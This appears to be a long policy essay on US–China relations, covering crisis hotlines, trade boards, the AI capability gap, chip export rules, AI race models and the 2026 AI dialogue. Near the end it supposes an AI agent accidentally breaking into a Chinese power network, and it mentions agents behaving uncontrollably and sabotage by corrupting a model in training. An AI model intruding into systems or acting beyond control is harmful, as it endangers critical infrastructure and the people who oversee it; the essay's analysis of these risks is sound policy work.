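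Research on the International Monetary Fund shows how hard this problem is to settle. Members can promise under Article VIII of its charter not to restrict payments for ordinary trade. Beth Simmons found in 2000 that countries that had made this promise imposed fewer restrictions. Jana von Stein (*Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, 2005) replied that these countries had usually met the conditions before they signed, and that most of the apparent effect disappeared once she allowed for this. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins then compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed, and again found an effect. These three careful studies drew on decades of data about one narrow promise and still did not produce agreement, and US–China relations provide much less evidence, with only one pair of countries and a handful of crises.

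The most useful evidence comes from cases where power or interests change but the institution stays the same, or the reverse. Keohane and Martin proposed this test, though they admitted that no case will separate the effects perfectly. If a government keeps obeying a rule it now wants to break, the rule is probably restraining it.

The World Trade Organization (WTO) offers evidence for both views. President George W. Bush put tariffs on imported steel in 2002 and lifted them in December 2003, after the WTO ruled against them and the European Union prepared to retaliate against about $2.2 billion of American exports. American manufacturers that used steel also wanted the tariffs lifted, but the ruling and the threat seem to have hurried his decision. Later American governments grew tired of such rulings and blocked the appointment of new judges to the WTO's appeals body, which stopped working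 in December 2019.

### The phone that nobody answered

The United States and China have built several channels to keep their militaries from colliding or misreading each other. In January 1998 they signed the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, which provides for regular meetings about safety at sea and in the air above it but did not set rules for encounters or create an emergency line. They also opened a direct line between their leaders that year. When NATO bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, Chinese President Jiang Zemin would not take President Clinton's calls for about a week.

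The maritime agreement was three years old when an American EP-3 surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan island on 1 April 2001. The Chinese pilot died, and the damaged American plane landed on the island with 24 people aboard. The American ambassador, Joseph Prueher, was a retired admiral who knew senior Chinese officers, but he could not get them on the phone in the first hours. Diplomats eventually secured the crew's release with a letter saying that the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without permission. Officials did not turn to the maritime agreement until September, when they held a special meeting in Guam on how to avoid another collision.

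A telephone link between the two defence ministries followed in 2008. Officials normally have to arrange calls in advance, which limits its use in a crisis that develops within minutes. Kurt Campbell, then President Biden's coordinator for Asia, said in 2021 that the hotline had rung in an empty room when the Americans tried it.

In August 2022 Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. China began large military exercises around the island, and on 5 August it cancelled planned talks between regional commanders, the annual defence policy talks and the maritime safety meetings. It closed these channels just as an accident became more likely. Some contact continued, including a meeting between the two defence ministers in Cambodia that November.

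On 4 February 2023 an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart the same day. China refused, and its defence ministry later said the United States had not created a proper atmosphere for talks. The refusal did little harm because the balloon carried nobody and fell into the sea, but it would have mattered much more after a collision between two crewed ships.

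Biden and Xi agreed to reopen the channels when they met in California on 15 November 2023. The two countries' top generals spoke by video that December, the maritime meetings resumed in April 2024, and regional commanders held their first call in September. Shortly before the summit, China had dismissed its defence minister, Li Shangfu, which removed one obstacle because he was under American sanctions.

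What each government thinks the channels are for explains this record better than poor equipment does. American officials usually describe them as a safety measure, needed most when relations are worst. Chinese officials tend to see them as a result of trust, to be withdrawn when Washington crosses a line over Taiwan. They have also complained that safety rules would make it easier for American ships and planes to keep operating near China's coast. A government that wants those flights to stop gains something if they remain dangerous, much as Schelling had advised Washington to raise the risk to Moscow over Berlin. The United States has also reduced contact as a penalty, as when Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld cut back military exchanges after the EP-3 crisis in 2001.

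### The Boards of Trade and Investment

The newest institutions deal with the economy. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to create a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, but left most of the design unsettled. Officials were still discussing the trade board's structure and functions in July, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026). The trade board's aims were modest from the start, and Washington was no longer asking China to change its economic system. The Wire China's *Trump’s Board of Trade Move Signals the U.S. has Given Up* (2026) described a plan to identify goods that the two countries would trade even when relations were strained, while keeping products such as the most advanced American chips off limits.

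The Board of Trade may discuss trade in non-sensitive goods, set up working groups and recommend products for lower tariffs. It cannot change tariffs itself, because each country must do that under its own laws. Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, oversee the board for the United States, and Vice Premier He Lifeng oversees it for China. Their deputies are supposed to meet at least once a quarter. The economist David Hebert complained in the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. and China created a new 'Trade Board'* (2026) that the board's two pages of procedures do not explain how the principals reach decisions or who judges whether each side has kept its word. Greer seemed to expect the two countries' leaders to judge compliance. In July he called the coming summit a moment for "making sure China is complying", according to ICAS (2026), a research institute in Washington.

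So far the board has approved two lists, each covering goods worth about $30 billion in 2024. China's list has 1,619 lines, mostly farm goods but also coal, cosmetics and medical devices. The American list has 77 categories of consumer goods and leaves out toys with Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China “30-for-30” Tariff Lists Are Out, But Rates And Timing Are Not* (2026). The equal totals suggest both governments were thinking about relative gains. China's commerce ministry said more than 90 per cent of the products would return to the ordinary tariffs that WTO members charge one another, according to Financial Express' *US, China agree to lower tariffs on $60 billion in goods* (2026). But publishing the lists changed no duties, and neither government set a date for the cuts.

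The US-China Board of Trade held its first meeting on 13 November and announced no agreement. The Straits Times' *China, US discuss tariffs, farm trade ahead of Xi-Trump meeting* (2026) reports that Beijing wants the tariff cuts before it buys more American farm goods, and that its purchases of farm goods other than soybeans were heading for a seven-year low. Keohane expected institutions to make this kind of linked bargain easier, but here the link has left the two sides stuck over who goes first. An agriculture group under the board met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November. Global Times' *1st meeting of agricultural working group under China-US Board of Trade* (2026) describes the discussions as constructive but reports no decisions. Trump had already told Xi on 19 November that the board had improved the balance between the two countries, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Says U.S.-China Board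 of Trade Has Brought Greater Balance* (2026).

The Board of Investment has produced even less than the trade board. The White House describes it as a forum for discussing investment. The September outcomes listed in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) include recommendations from the trade board but none from the investment board. The president, advised by a committee of American officials, still has the power to block a Chinese takeover in the United States.

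Neither board has yet faced a serious dispute, and the precedent is discouraging. AllSides' *US, China Agree to Hold Regular Talks* (2023) reports that the two governments set up a commercial working group in August 2023 that was to meet twice a year. Less than two years later, their tariffs on each other passed 100 per cent. The boards could still help officials settle small problems, such as a delayed meat licence, without involving the two leaders.

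### Do the channels work only when both leaders want calm?

The timing of dangerous encounters in the air suggests that the leaders' wishes matter more than military talks. The Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade. The surge began in late 2021, when the maritime talks were still running. In December 2023 Admiral John Aquilino, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, said the intercepts seemed to have stopped since the summit in California. The regular military talks had not yet restarted, so Chinese pilots apparently changed their behaviour because of a decision at the top.

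One important case supports the other side. In October 2020, when relations were so bad that each country had recently closed one of the other's consulates, American intelligence suggested that Chinese leaders feared an American attack. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, called his counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, to say that none was coming. Li took that call and another from Milley on 8 January 2021, two days after the riot at the US Capitol. Nobody can show that China would have acted rashly without the calls, but in line with Keohane's theory, Milley gave a worried rival information that it might not have believed from a public statement.

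Whether the channels worked seems to have depended on what each government wanted from the crisis. In 2020 both feared a war that neither intended, and the channel worked despite their hostility. In 2022 and 2023 Beijing withheld contact because it wanted Washington to feel its anger. The channels can therefore correct a false alarm between hostile governments, but so far they have not stopped either government from deliberately putting pressure on the other.

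A firmer agreement could improve on this a little. The two militaries plan a memorandum on crisis communication, which could name the officer who must answer a call and set a time limit. Refusing a call would then break a specific promise, which is harder for a government to do than decline an invitation. The same applies to the new incident channel for AI. Beijing could still leave a call unanswered, but Washington would learn something from that.

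## Does AI shift power fast enough to make the two states race?

China's economic growth has shifted power too slowly to cause a war in the way the bargaining model describes. People who fear an AI race think AI could shift power fast enough, but their argument combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that AI changes what states can do in war and in the economy, that the change comes suddenly, and that whoever gets there first stays ahead.

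### Does AI change the balance of power?

The clearest evidence of a military effect comes from hacking. The British AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), both government bodies, tested Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, on 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's software. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, the leading American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the flaws, and Kimi K3 on none. A state with that advantage might do real damage to an enemy's networks in the first hours of a war. But defenders can use the same models to find flaws and repair them, and a war over Taiwan would also depend on ships, missiles and distance, which AI models don't change quickly.

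Jeffrey Ding made the best case against AI shifting economic power quickly in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argued that technologies with many uses, such as electricity, change the balance of power only as they spread through the whole economy, which takes decades. American factories did not run most of their machines on electricity until about 40 years after the first power stations opened. The country that uses a technology most widely gains the most, even if another country invented it. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled further ahead economically. Ding attributes this to America's training of many ordinary engineers who could install new machinery across many industries.

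If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in the best models will matter little. But Ding's cases all involve technologies that people had to install, and AI that could do engineers' work might spread faster. An intelligence agency can also start using a hacking tool without waiting for the rest of the economy.

### Could the change be sudden, and would it last?

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at designing machines would design even better ones, leading to what he called an intelligence explosion. AI research is mostly software work, so a model that writes good code can help build its successor. OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese developers all say their models already speed up their research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

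Faster AI progress would make the same lag matter more. If some useful ability doubles every eight months, a country seven months behind has a little over half the leader's ability. If the ability doubled every two months instead, the same lag would leave that country with less than a tenth of the leader's ability.

Research also needs experiments, which take chips and time, and later improvements may be harder to find. Even a very fast laboratory would have to wait for someone to build the factories and weapons it designed. A sudden jump in capability is therefore easier to imagine in hacking than in steelmaking or shipbuilding.

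Past leads in military technology have been short. Britain launched HMS Dreadnought in 1906, which made every older battleship much less valuable, including those in its own large fleet, and Germany launched its first ship of the same type two years later. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years, partly because Soviet spies copied the design. AI may be even easier to copy, because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that can be stolen, though a thief would also need a great many chips to run the model widely or train the next one. The strongest argument that an AI lead could last longer is that a leader whose AI improves itself might get too far ahead to catch before anyone could copy it, or might use its lead to hold the others back.

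### How far behind is China?

Several organisations have tried to measure the current gap between the two countries. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines many tests into a single index and converts the gap into months. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, publishes its own index, and Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives that index's scores for late November. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* covers chips and revenue, and estimates each country's compute partly from customs records.

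| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese lag on Epoch's index since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 | Epoch AI |
| Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro in CAISI's tests | About 8 months | The Decoder |
| Best public models on Artificial Analysis' index, November 2026 | US 65, China 47 | Tom's Hardware |
| Location of AI compute added since 2022 | US 72%, China about 10% | Epoch AI |
| Compute in Huawei's AI chips, 2026 | Under 4% of Nvidia's | Epoch AI |
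| AI revenue of six leading Chinese firms | About 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined | Epoch AI |

Other estimates of the gap are much smaller. Stanford's 2026 AI Index concluded that it had effectively closed, according to State of AI. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued after Kimi K3's release that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The estimates differ partly because of timing. In July, Kimi K3 trailed only the two newest American models on Artificial Analysis' index, but American companies have since released stronger ones.

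The measured gap between American and Chinese models also depends on the test. DeepSeek presented its V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models, but private tests by CAISI, a US government agency, put it near GPT-5, which was eight months older. V4 Pro came close to the best American models in mathematics but not in hacking or abstract reasoning. CAISI concluded that the gap was widening, while Artificial Analysis' index showed it holding fairly steady. The Decoder warned that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

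People also confuse the gap between countries with the gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by four months on average. Many of the best open models are Chinese, but this figure does not measure the gap between China and the United States.

Epoch's index dates each model by its public release. American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly, so the newsletter ChinaTalk adds about two months to the American lead. Seven to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the lead for the autumn of 2026. Tom's Hardware says the gap in public models could grow to nine months, but it names no source for this projection.

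The compute figures are less certain than they look in the table, because they count chips by location and Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Smuggling adds to the uncertainty. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of about a third of China's total compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100-equivalents, one from counting chips and the other from how much computing work Chinese companies needed to do. Despite the close match, ChinaTalk claims confidence only to within a factor of ten.

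The gap may be smaller in everyday use, which matters more under Ding's theory. China's official internet agency counted 515 million users of generative AI in mid-2025, more than the population of the United States. But Microsoft estimated late that year that about 16 per cent of working-age people in China used AI, against 28 per cent in the United States, although its estimate may miss much of the use on Chinese apps. Revenue is a poor measure of use because Chinese models are cheap and many are free to download.

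### How much do Chinese developers gain by following?

Chinese developers save money and time by staying a few months behind. The best-known method is distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a more capable one. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider behind the leader faces less wind. A follower can also read about techniques that have already worked, buy training material after its price has fallen, or steal secrets.

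The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, estimates that the top American developers have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Based on how models have improved with compute in the past, that should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen times as much is four doublings, so each doubling adds only a little over three months. The institute thinks distillation cuts the American lead by about six and a half months, which leaves a gap close to the one Epoch observes.

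On this estimate, Chinese developers would be about twice as far behind if they couldn't follow American ones. The figure for distillation is based on little evidence, mainly experiments by DeepSeek, and the rest of the gap could have other explanations. Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind, said distillation alone could not explain Kimi K3's results, according to The Decoder's *Just like Deepseek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*. Moonshot attributes those results to its own changes to the model's design. If Moonshot is right, blocking distillation would slow it less than the estimate implies.

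American companies are now testing this by making distillation harder. Anthropic hides its models' full reasoning from users and says early evidence suggests this and other measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. But a customer who uses a model to write software can still see the code and most of the steps the model took. Resellers in China also offer access to Claude, Anthropic's model, through foreign accounts, and some sell their customers' exchanges with it as training data.

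### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Since 2022 the United States has required licences to ship its best AI chips to China. Chinese companies responded by renting the same chips in other countries, and data centres multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later.

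Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will give a company based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100 chips. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts it at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. BIS adds up the computing power of data centres that share work, so an operator can't avoid the rule by splitting a contract between buildings. Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies count as Chinese. The rule also covers companies based in Macau and several other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea.

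Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold had 90 days to get a licence, and BIS has since set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to VOA (2026). BIS will decide licence applications case by case. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers must also check who a data centre's customers are and treat a refusal to say as a warning sign.

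A US rule now requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, whoever will use them, with an exception for American companies that file monthly reports. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also describes a separate requirement for the United Arab Emirates. The rule tightens checks on factories that make advanced chips for foreign designers, and it formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and which the Trump administration never enforced.

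The US chip curbs leave two gaps. Chinese companies may still rent large amounts of computing power abroad if they use it only to recommend products or content, as shopping and video apps do. They can also keep renting chips inside the United States, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026).

Courts might also reject part of the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS used to tell companies that its regulations did not cover selling computing power as a service. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026, but it never became law. BIS now maintains that its rules have forbidden such rentals since 2023, a claim that National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) mocks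 as a surprise to everyone concerned.

The November rule was a change of direction. In January BIS had announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider sales to China of the H200, a more powerful chip than the H100. Rush Doshi, who worked on China in the Biden White House, attributed the November rule to the controversy around Jensen Huang, the industry's best-known opponent of chip controls, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive days before. If Doshi is right, the timing had more to do with politics in Washington than with any new measurement of the gap.

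Before the rule, the Institute for Progress expected China to rent nearly a third of its advanced compute overseas by the end of 2027. Moonshot is especially exposed to losing overseas compute. A person familiar with its operations told Reuters that if it lost all access abroad, the time between its major releases could stretch from the usual six months to a year or more. Its next flagship model, Kimi K4, might then appear around the middle of 2027. Moonshot has been looking for computing power in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

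Zhipu, another leading Chinese developer, had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November and missed the date. One of Reuters' sources partly blamed American defences against distillation. The rule was only days old, so it can't explain the missed date, but the source thought it could now push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. These accounts are early evidence at best, because they come from unnamed people and companies often miss release dates for ordinary reasons.

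Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap to widen in the near term, but thinks a move to Chinese chips could later leave China's industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. The move would take time. Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT can do 2 quadrillion simple calculations a second, while Nvidia's Rubin can do between 35 and 50 quadrillion, according to Tom's Hardware. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could fall to around 1 per cent of Nvidia's by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

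China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the day after the announcement, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. The rule strained the unwritten bargain behind the trade truce, under which Washington held off on new technology restrictions while China kept shipping critical minerals. The rule also illustrates the security dilemma, because Americans can describe it as closing a loophole in a defensive policy, while the Chinese see a rival trying to keep them permanently behind.

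### Why a race can make everyone less safe

*Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models the pressure on teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will cause no disaster if it wins. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, so a careful team needs more skill to stay ahead.

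A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins without a disaster, and everyone gets 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. Teams don't mind who wins when e is 0, and think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose there are two teams, the leader is ahead by 0.3 in skill, enmity is 0.6, and both teams know this. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the follower can win by choosing just under 0.3. Winning is then worth almost 0.3 to the follower and losing is worth 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so it chooses to win. The leader can prevent this by lowering its safety to 0.5. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win, which would be worth less to it than losing, at 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. The leader therefore wins, with a 50 per cent chance of disaster.

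In this version, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, capped at 1. If enmity rises to 1, the risk of disaster rises to 70 per cent. If enmity instead stays at 0.6 and the lead grows to 0.6, the leader can be completely safe.

Now suppose that no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, except that each level between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With enmity still at 0.6, two teams both choose a safety level of about 0.83, and the risk is 17 per cent. Five teams choose about 0.33, and the risk is 67 per cent. When two teams know each other's skill, the risk averages 48 per cent over all possible leads. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that more teams, more enmity and better information could each make disaster more likely in their model.

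In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found that learning how far apart rivals are can either lower or raise the risk. If rivals discover that they are far apart, the one behind has little reason to gamble and the leader can be careful, but if they discover that they are close, both have more reason to cut corners. In their two-team example, learning the true lead reduces the risk only if it is larger than 0.5, which happens a quarter of the time.

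Both governments could therefore safely know about a clear American lead over China. But the leading American companies are much closer to one another than to their Chinese competitors, and the model applies regardless of which country a team comes from. Much of the pressure on an American company to hurry may therefore come from other American companies.

The model also assumes the third claim, that the first team to finish wins everything. If a follower can catch up within a few months, a team loses less by coming second, so teams have less reason to gamble. The model also assumes that safety work always slows a team down, which is often true of testing but not of work that also makes an AI model more reliable.

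### Are the two countries running the same race?

American officials talk about AI as a contest with a winner. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, praised the November rule for protecting American leadership in "the race for super intelligence".

Chinese plans give more attention to using AI. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, which covered industry, science, consumer goods and public services, set a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030. The Hindustan Times opinion article *China's Z.ai and America's Self-Defeating AI Strategy* (2025) describes it as a plan to put Chinese models into key industries and sell Chinese AI and hardware to poorer countries.

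Others think Beijing wants to dominate AI worldwide. That was the conclusion of *China AI Infrastructure Surge* (2025), a report by a think tank and Strider, an American company that sells intelligence on such risks. The report cited a research institute linked to the Chinese government, which counted more than 250 AI data centres built or announced in China by mid-2024. China's national AI plan of 2017 did aim to make the country a world leader by 2030. But data centres can train frontier models or run factory software, so their number doesn't show which Beijing cares about more. Whatever the government's priorities, some Chinese companies are openly trying to build AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.

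It is more revealing that Chinese developers have published the weights of some of the country's strongest models. A government that expected such models to decide the balance of power would probably have stopped them. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, attributed the releases mostly to "strategic blindness" in Beijing about what AI could do. He also thought Chinese companies gave models away partly because they lacked the chips to serve many customers. So far Beijing has not behaved like a government racing for a decisive lead, though it could change its mind quickly.

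Zilan Qian of GovAI, a research centre, argues that Americans are more afraid of China's progress in AI than the measured gap justifies. She asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States had to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She thinks that people respond to reassuring measurements by pointing to some other Chinese advantage, such as talent, electricity or data, and that much of what they believe about these advantages is wrong or has little to do with frontier AI.

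China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses most of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Some star researchers have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese developers train their models largely on the same, mostly Western, internet as everyone else.

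Qian's evidence is good on the inputs to frontier AI, but it is a weaker answer to people who agree with Ding, because a country that is behind in the best models could still gain more from ordinary ones. American officials may also worry about even a small chance of being overtaken because they think the consequences would be terrible, and a seven-month lead doesn't make that worry unreasonable. In the race model, though, misplaced fear lowers safety. A leader that is ahead by 0.3 but believes it is ahead by only 0.15 would cut its safety level from 0.5 to 0.25.

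Washington is trying to stay ahead in frontier AI, while Beijing's plans are mostly about applying AI, so the two governments do not seem to be racing for the same thing. A race could still happen, because Chinese companies are trying to catch up at the frontier, and American companies would hurry if they feared being overtaken, even if Beijing had no plan to overtake them. But nobody has measured how much of the American companies' hurry comes from fear of China.

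### Would a rival sabotage the leader?

If AI were likely to give one state a decisive advantage, the other would have a motive to act before its rival gained it. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang applied this logic in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They expected states to treat a rival's attempt to dominate through AI as a threat to their survival and to sabotage it, and they expected the prospect of sabotage to deter such attempts. They called this form of deterrence mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

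Sabotage could begin with spying and hidden interference, such as corrupting a model while it trains, then move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally to bombing. The authors thought the great powers were already roughly in this situation, because large AI projects are hard to hide and easy to damage. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating what would provoke an attack, building data centres away from cities and making projects easier to inspect. They also opposed a secret American crash programme to build superintelligence, because China would probably discover it and respond.

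In a response, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND doubted that sabotage could reliably stop a rival's progress, and thought that preparing for it could make a crisis more dangerous. Destroying a data centre would delay a project, but the company would still have its researchers and probably copies of its models elsewhere. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objected that spies might count chips correctly and still miss an important new method. They might also mistake ordinary work for a bid for dominance and prompt an unjustified attack.

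Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence doesn't need perfect information or a precise line, because a government unsure what will provoke its rival has reason to be careful. That is true if the government believes the threat, and Debs and Monteiro's conditions for a believable threat apply here too. Hidden interference may be safe enough for a rival to risk, but bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is almost certainly too dangerous.

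China is currently behind, so it has the stronger motive for sabotage, but the United States has better tools for cyberattacks, if hacking tests are a guide. To act on that motive, Chinese leaders would also have to believe that American AI was about to become decisive. They allow China's best models to be published, which suggests they don't believe this yet.

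## What have the US–China AI talks produced so far?

American and Chinese officials first held formal talks on AI in May 2024. Since then the two governments have agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, started a dialogue and promised a channel for AI incidents. The American government says they also reached an understanding about AI in war. In their public statements about these meetings, neither government has offered to slow its AI development.

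### Geneva and Lima, 2024

Biden and Xi agreed to talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023, and delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the two governments sent very different teams. The foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's team, supported by officials from the science, planning, internet and industry agencies. The National Security Council and the State Department led the American team, which included officials who worked on AI safety and critical technologies. China mostly treated the meeting as a way to steady the relationship, while the Americans wanted to discuss particular risks.

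The two sides issued no joint statement and agreed on no project. Both called the talks "constructive", but American officials complained about the misuse of AI, including by China, and Chinese officials complained about American chip controls. China also wanted the United Nations to lead on global AI rules, a proposal the Americans did not endorse.

*How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) links the meeting's limited progress to the mismatch between the delegations. That is plausible, because a diplomat and an engineer can't usefully compare methods for testing a model. But better-matched teams would have run into the same dispute over chips.

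Biden and Xi went further when they met in Lima in November 2024. The White House reported that they had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons and that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly. The Chinese government's summary repeated this position, according to *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì* in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai. The article added that the Geneva talks had apparently not covered nuclear decisions, so they may have contributed little to the Lima statement.

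The United States had already promised, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, to keep a human involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new part was China's agreement. The statement did not cover the information a leader would rely on. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision. In the terms Downs, Rocke and Barsoom used for treaties, this was a shallow commitment, because neither government is known to have wanted a machine to decide.

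### From Beijing to New York, 2026

The two governments had planned a second round of AI talks, but Geopolitechs describes the American government as lukewarm about it after Trump returned to office. Most bargaining over AI concerned chips. Interest revived in spring 2026. According to Fudan University in Shanghai, the Wall Street Journal reported on 6 May that both governments were considering an official dialogue, with Bessent leading the American side.

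Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. Four days after he left, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two presidents had agreed to a dialogue between their governments on AI, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports. Guo gave no date, agenda or list of participants. The White House had not formally announced a dialogue by then, and Trump sounded less certain that the two sides had agreed to one. He told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails and that some might follow, but that it was "a little hard" to propose them "when we are competing with each other".

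Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two "A.I. superpowers" would set up a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminals and terrorists. He also mentioned the sudden jump in ability shown by Anthropic's Mythos model. That jump may therefore have influenced the American decision to resume talks as much as diplomacy did.

The first exchange took place in New York on Sunday 20 September, three days before Xi arrived for a state visit. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that Vice Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation and Bessent led the American one, with the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also present. Its only sentence on AI adds nothing to the headline. China's commerce ministry later called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultation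 mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

That made the officials who negotiate tariffs responsible for the AI talks. Bessent and He have the authority to make deals and can trade a concession on one subject for one on another, as Keohane would have expected. But they are not AI specialists, and any quarrel over soybeans or rare earths could now disrupt the AI talks. The trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and nobody has explained whether the AI dialogue would continue without it.

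### The dialogue and the incident channel

The two governments announced the results of Xi's visit separately. The White House published *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) late on 25 September. China's foreign ministry issued its own eight-point list, according to Reuters' *China, US agree to $30 billion tariff cut, AI dialogue* (2026).

The White House and Chinese passages on AI, both quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical. Both describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House wrote that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese wrote that the countries had agreed to establish it and would hold the next exchange "in November 2026". The White House also reported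 that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), but the Chinese text kept "AI".

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which events would be serious enough to use the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Arabic-language news site Arab48 (2026) noted that the White House had not named the agencies that would run the channel. Before the summit, Bessent had given two examples of the risks he had in mind: AI agents behaving uncontrollably and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Nearly two months later, it was still not public who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in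 November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Whether the channel works depends on these details. Suppose an AI agent run by an American company accidentally breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to the United States and think there is an even chance that it was deliberate. An American official then calls to explain that it was an accident. A government that had attacked on purpose would probably say the same, which is Fearon's point about messages that carry no penalty for bluffing. If every innocent government and nine in ten guilty ones would claim an accident, the call lowers the Chinese estimate of the chance that the intrusion was deliberate only from 50 to 47 per cent.

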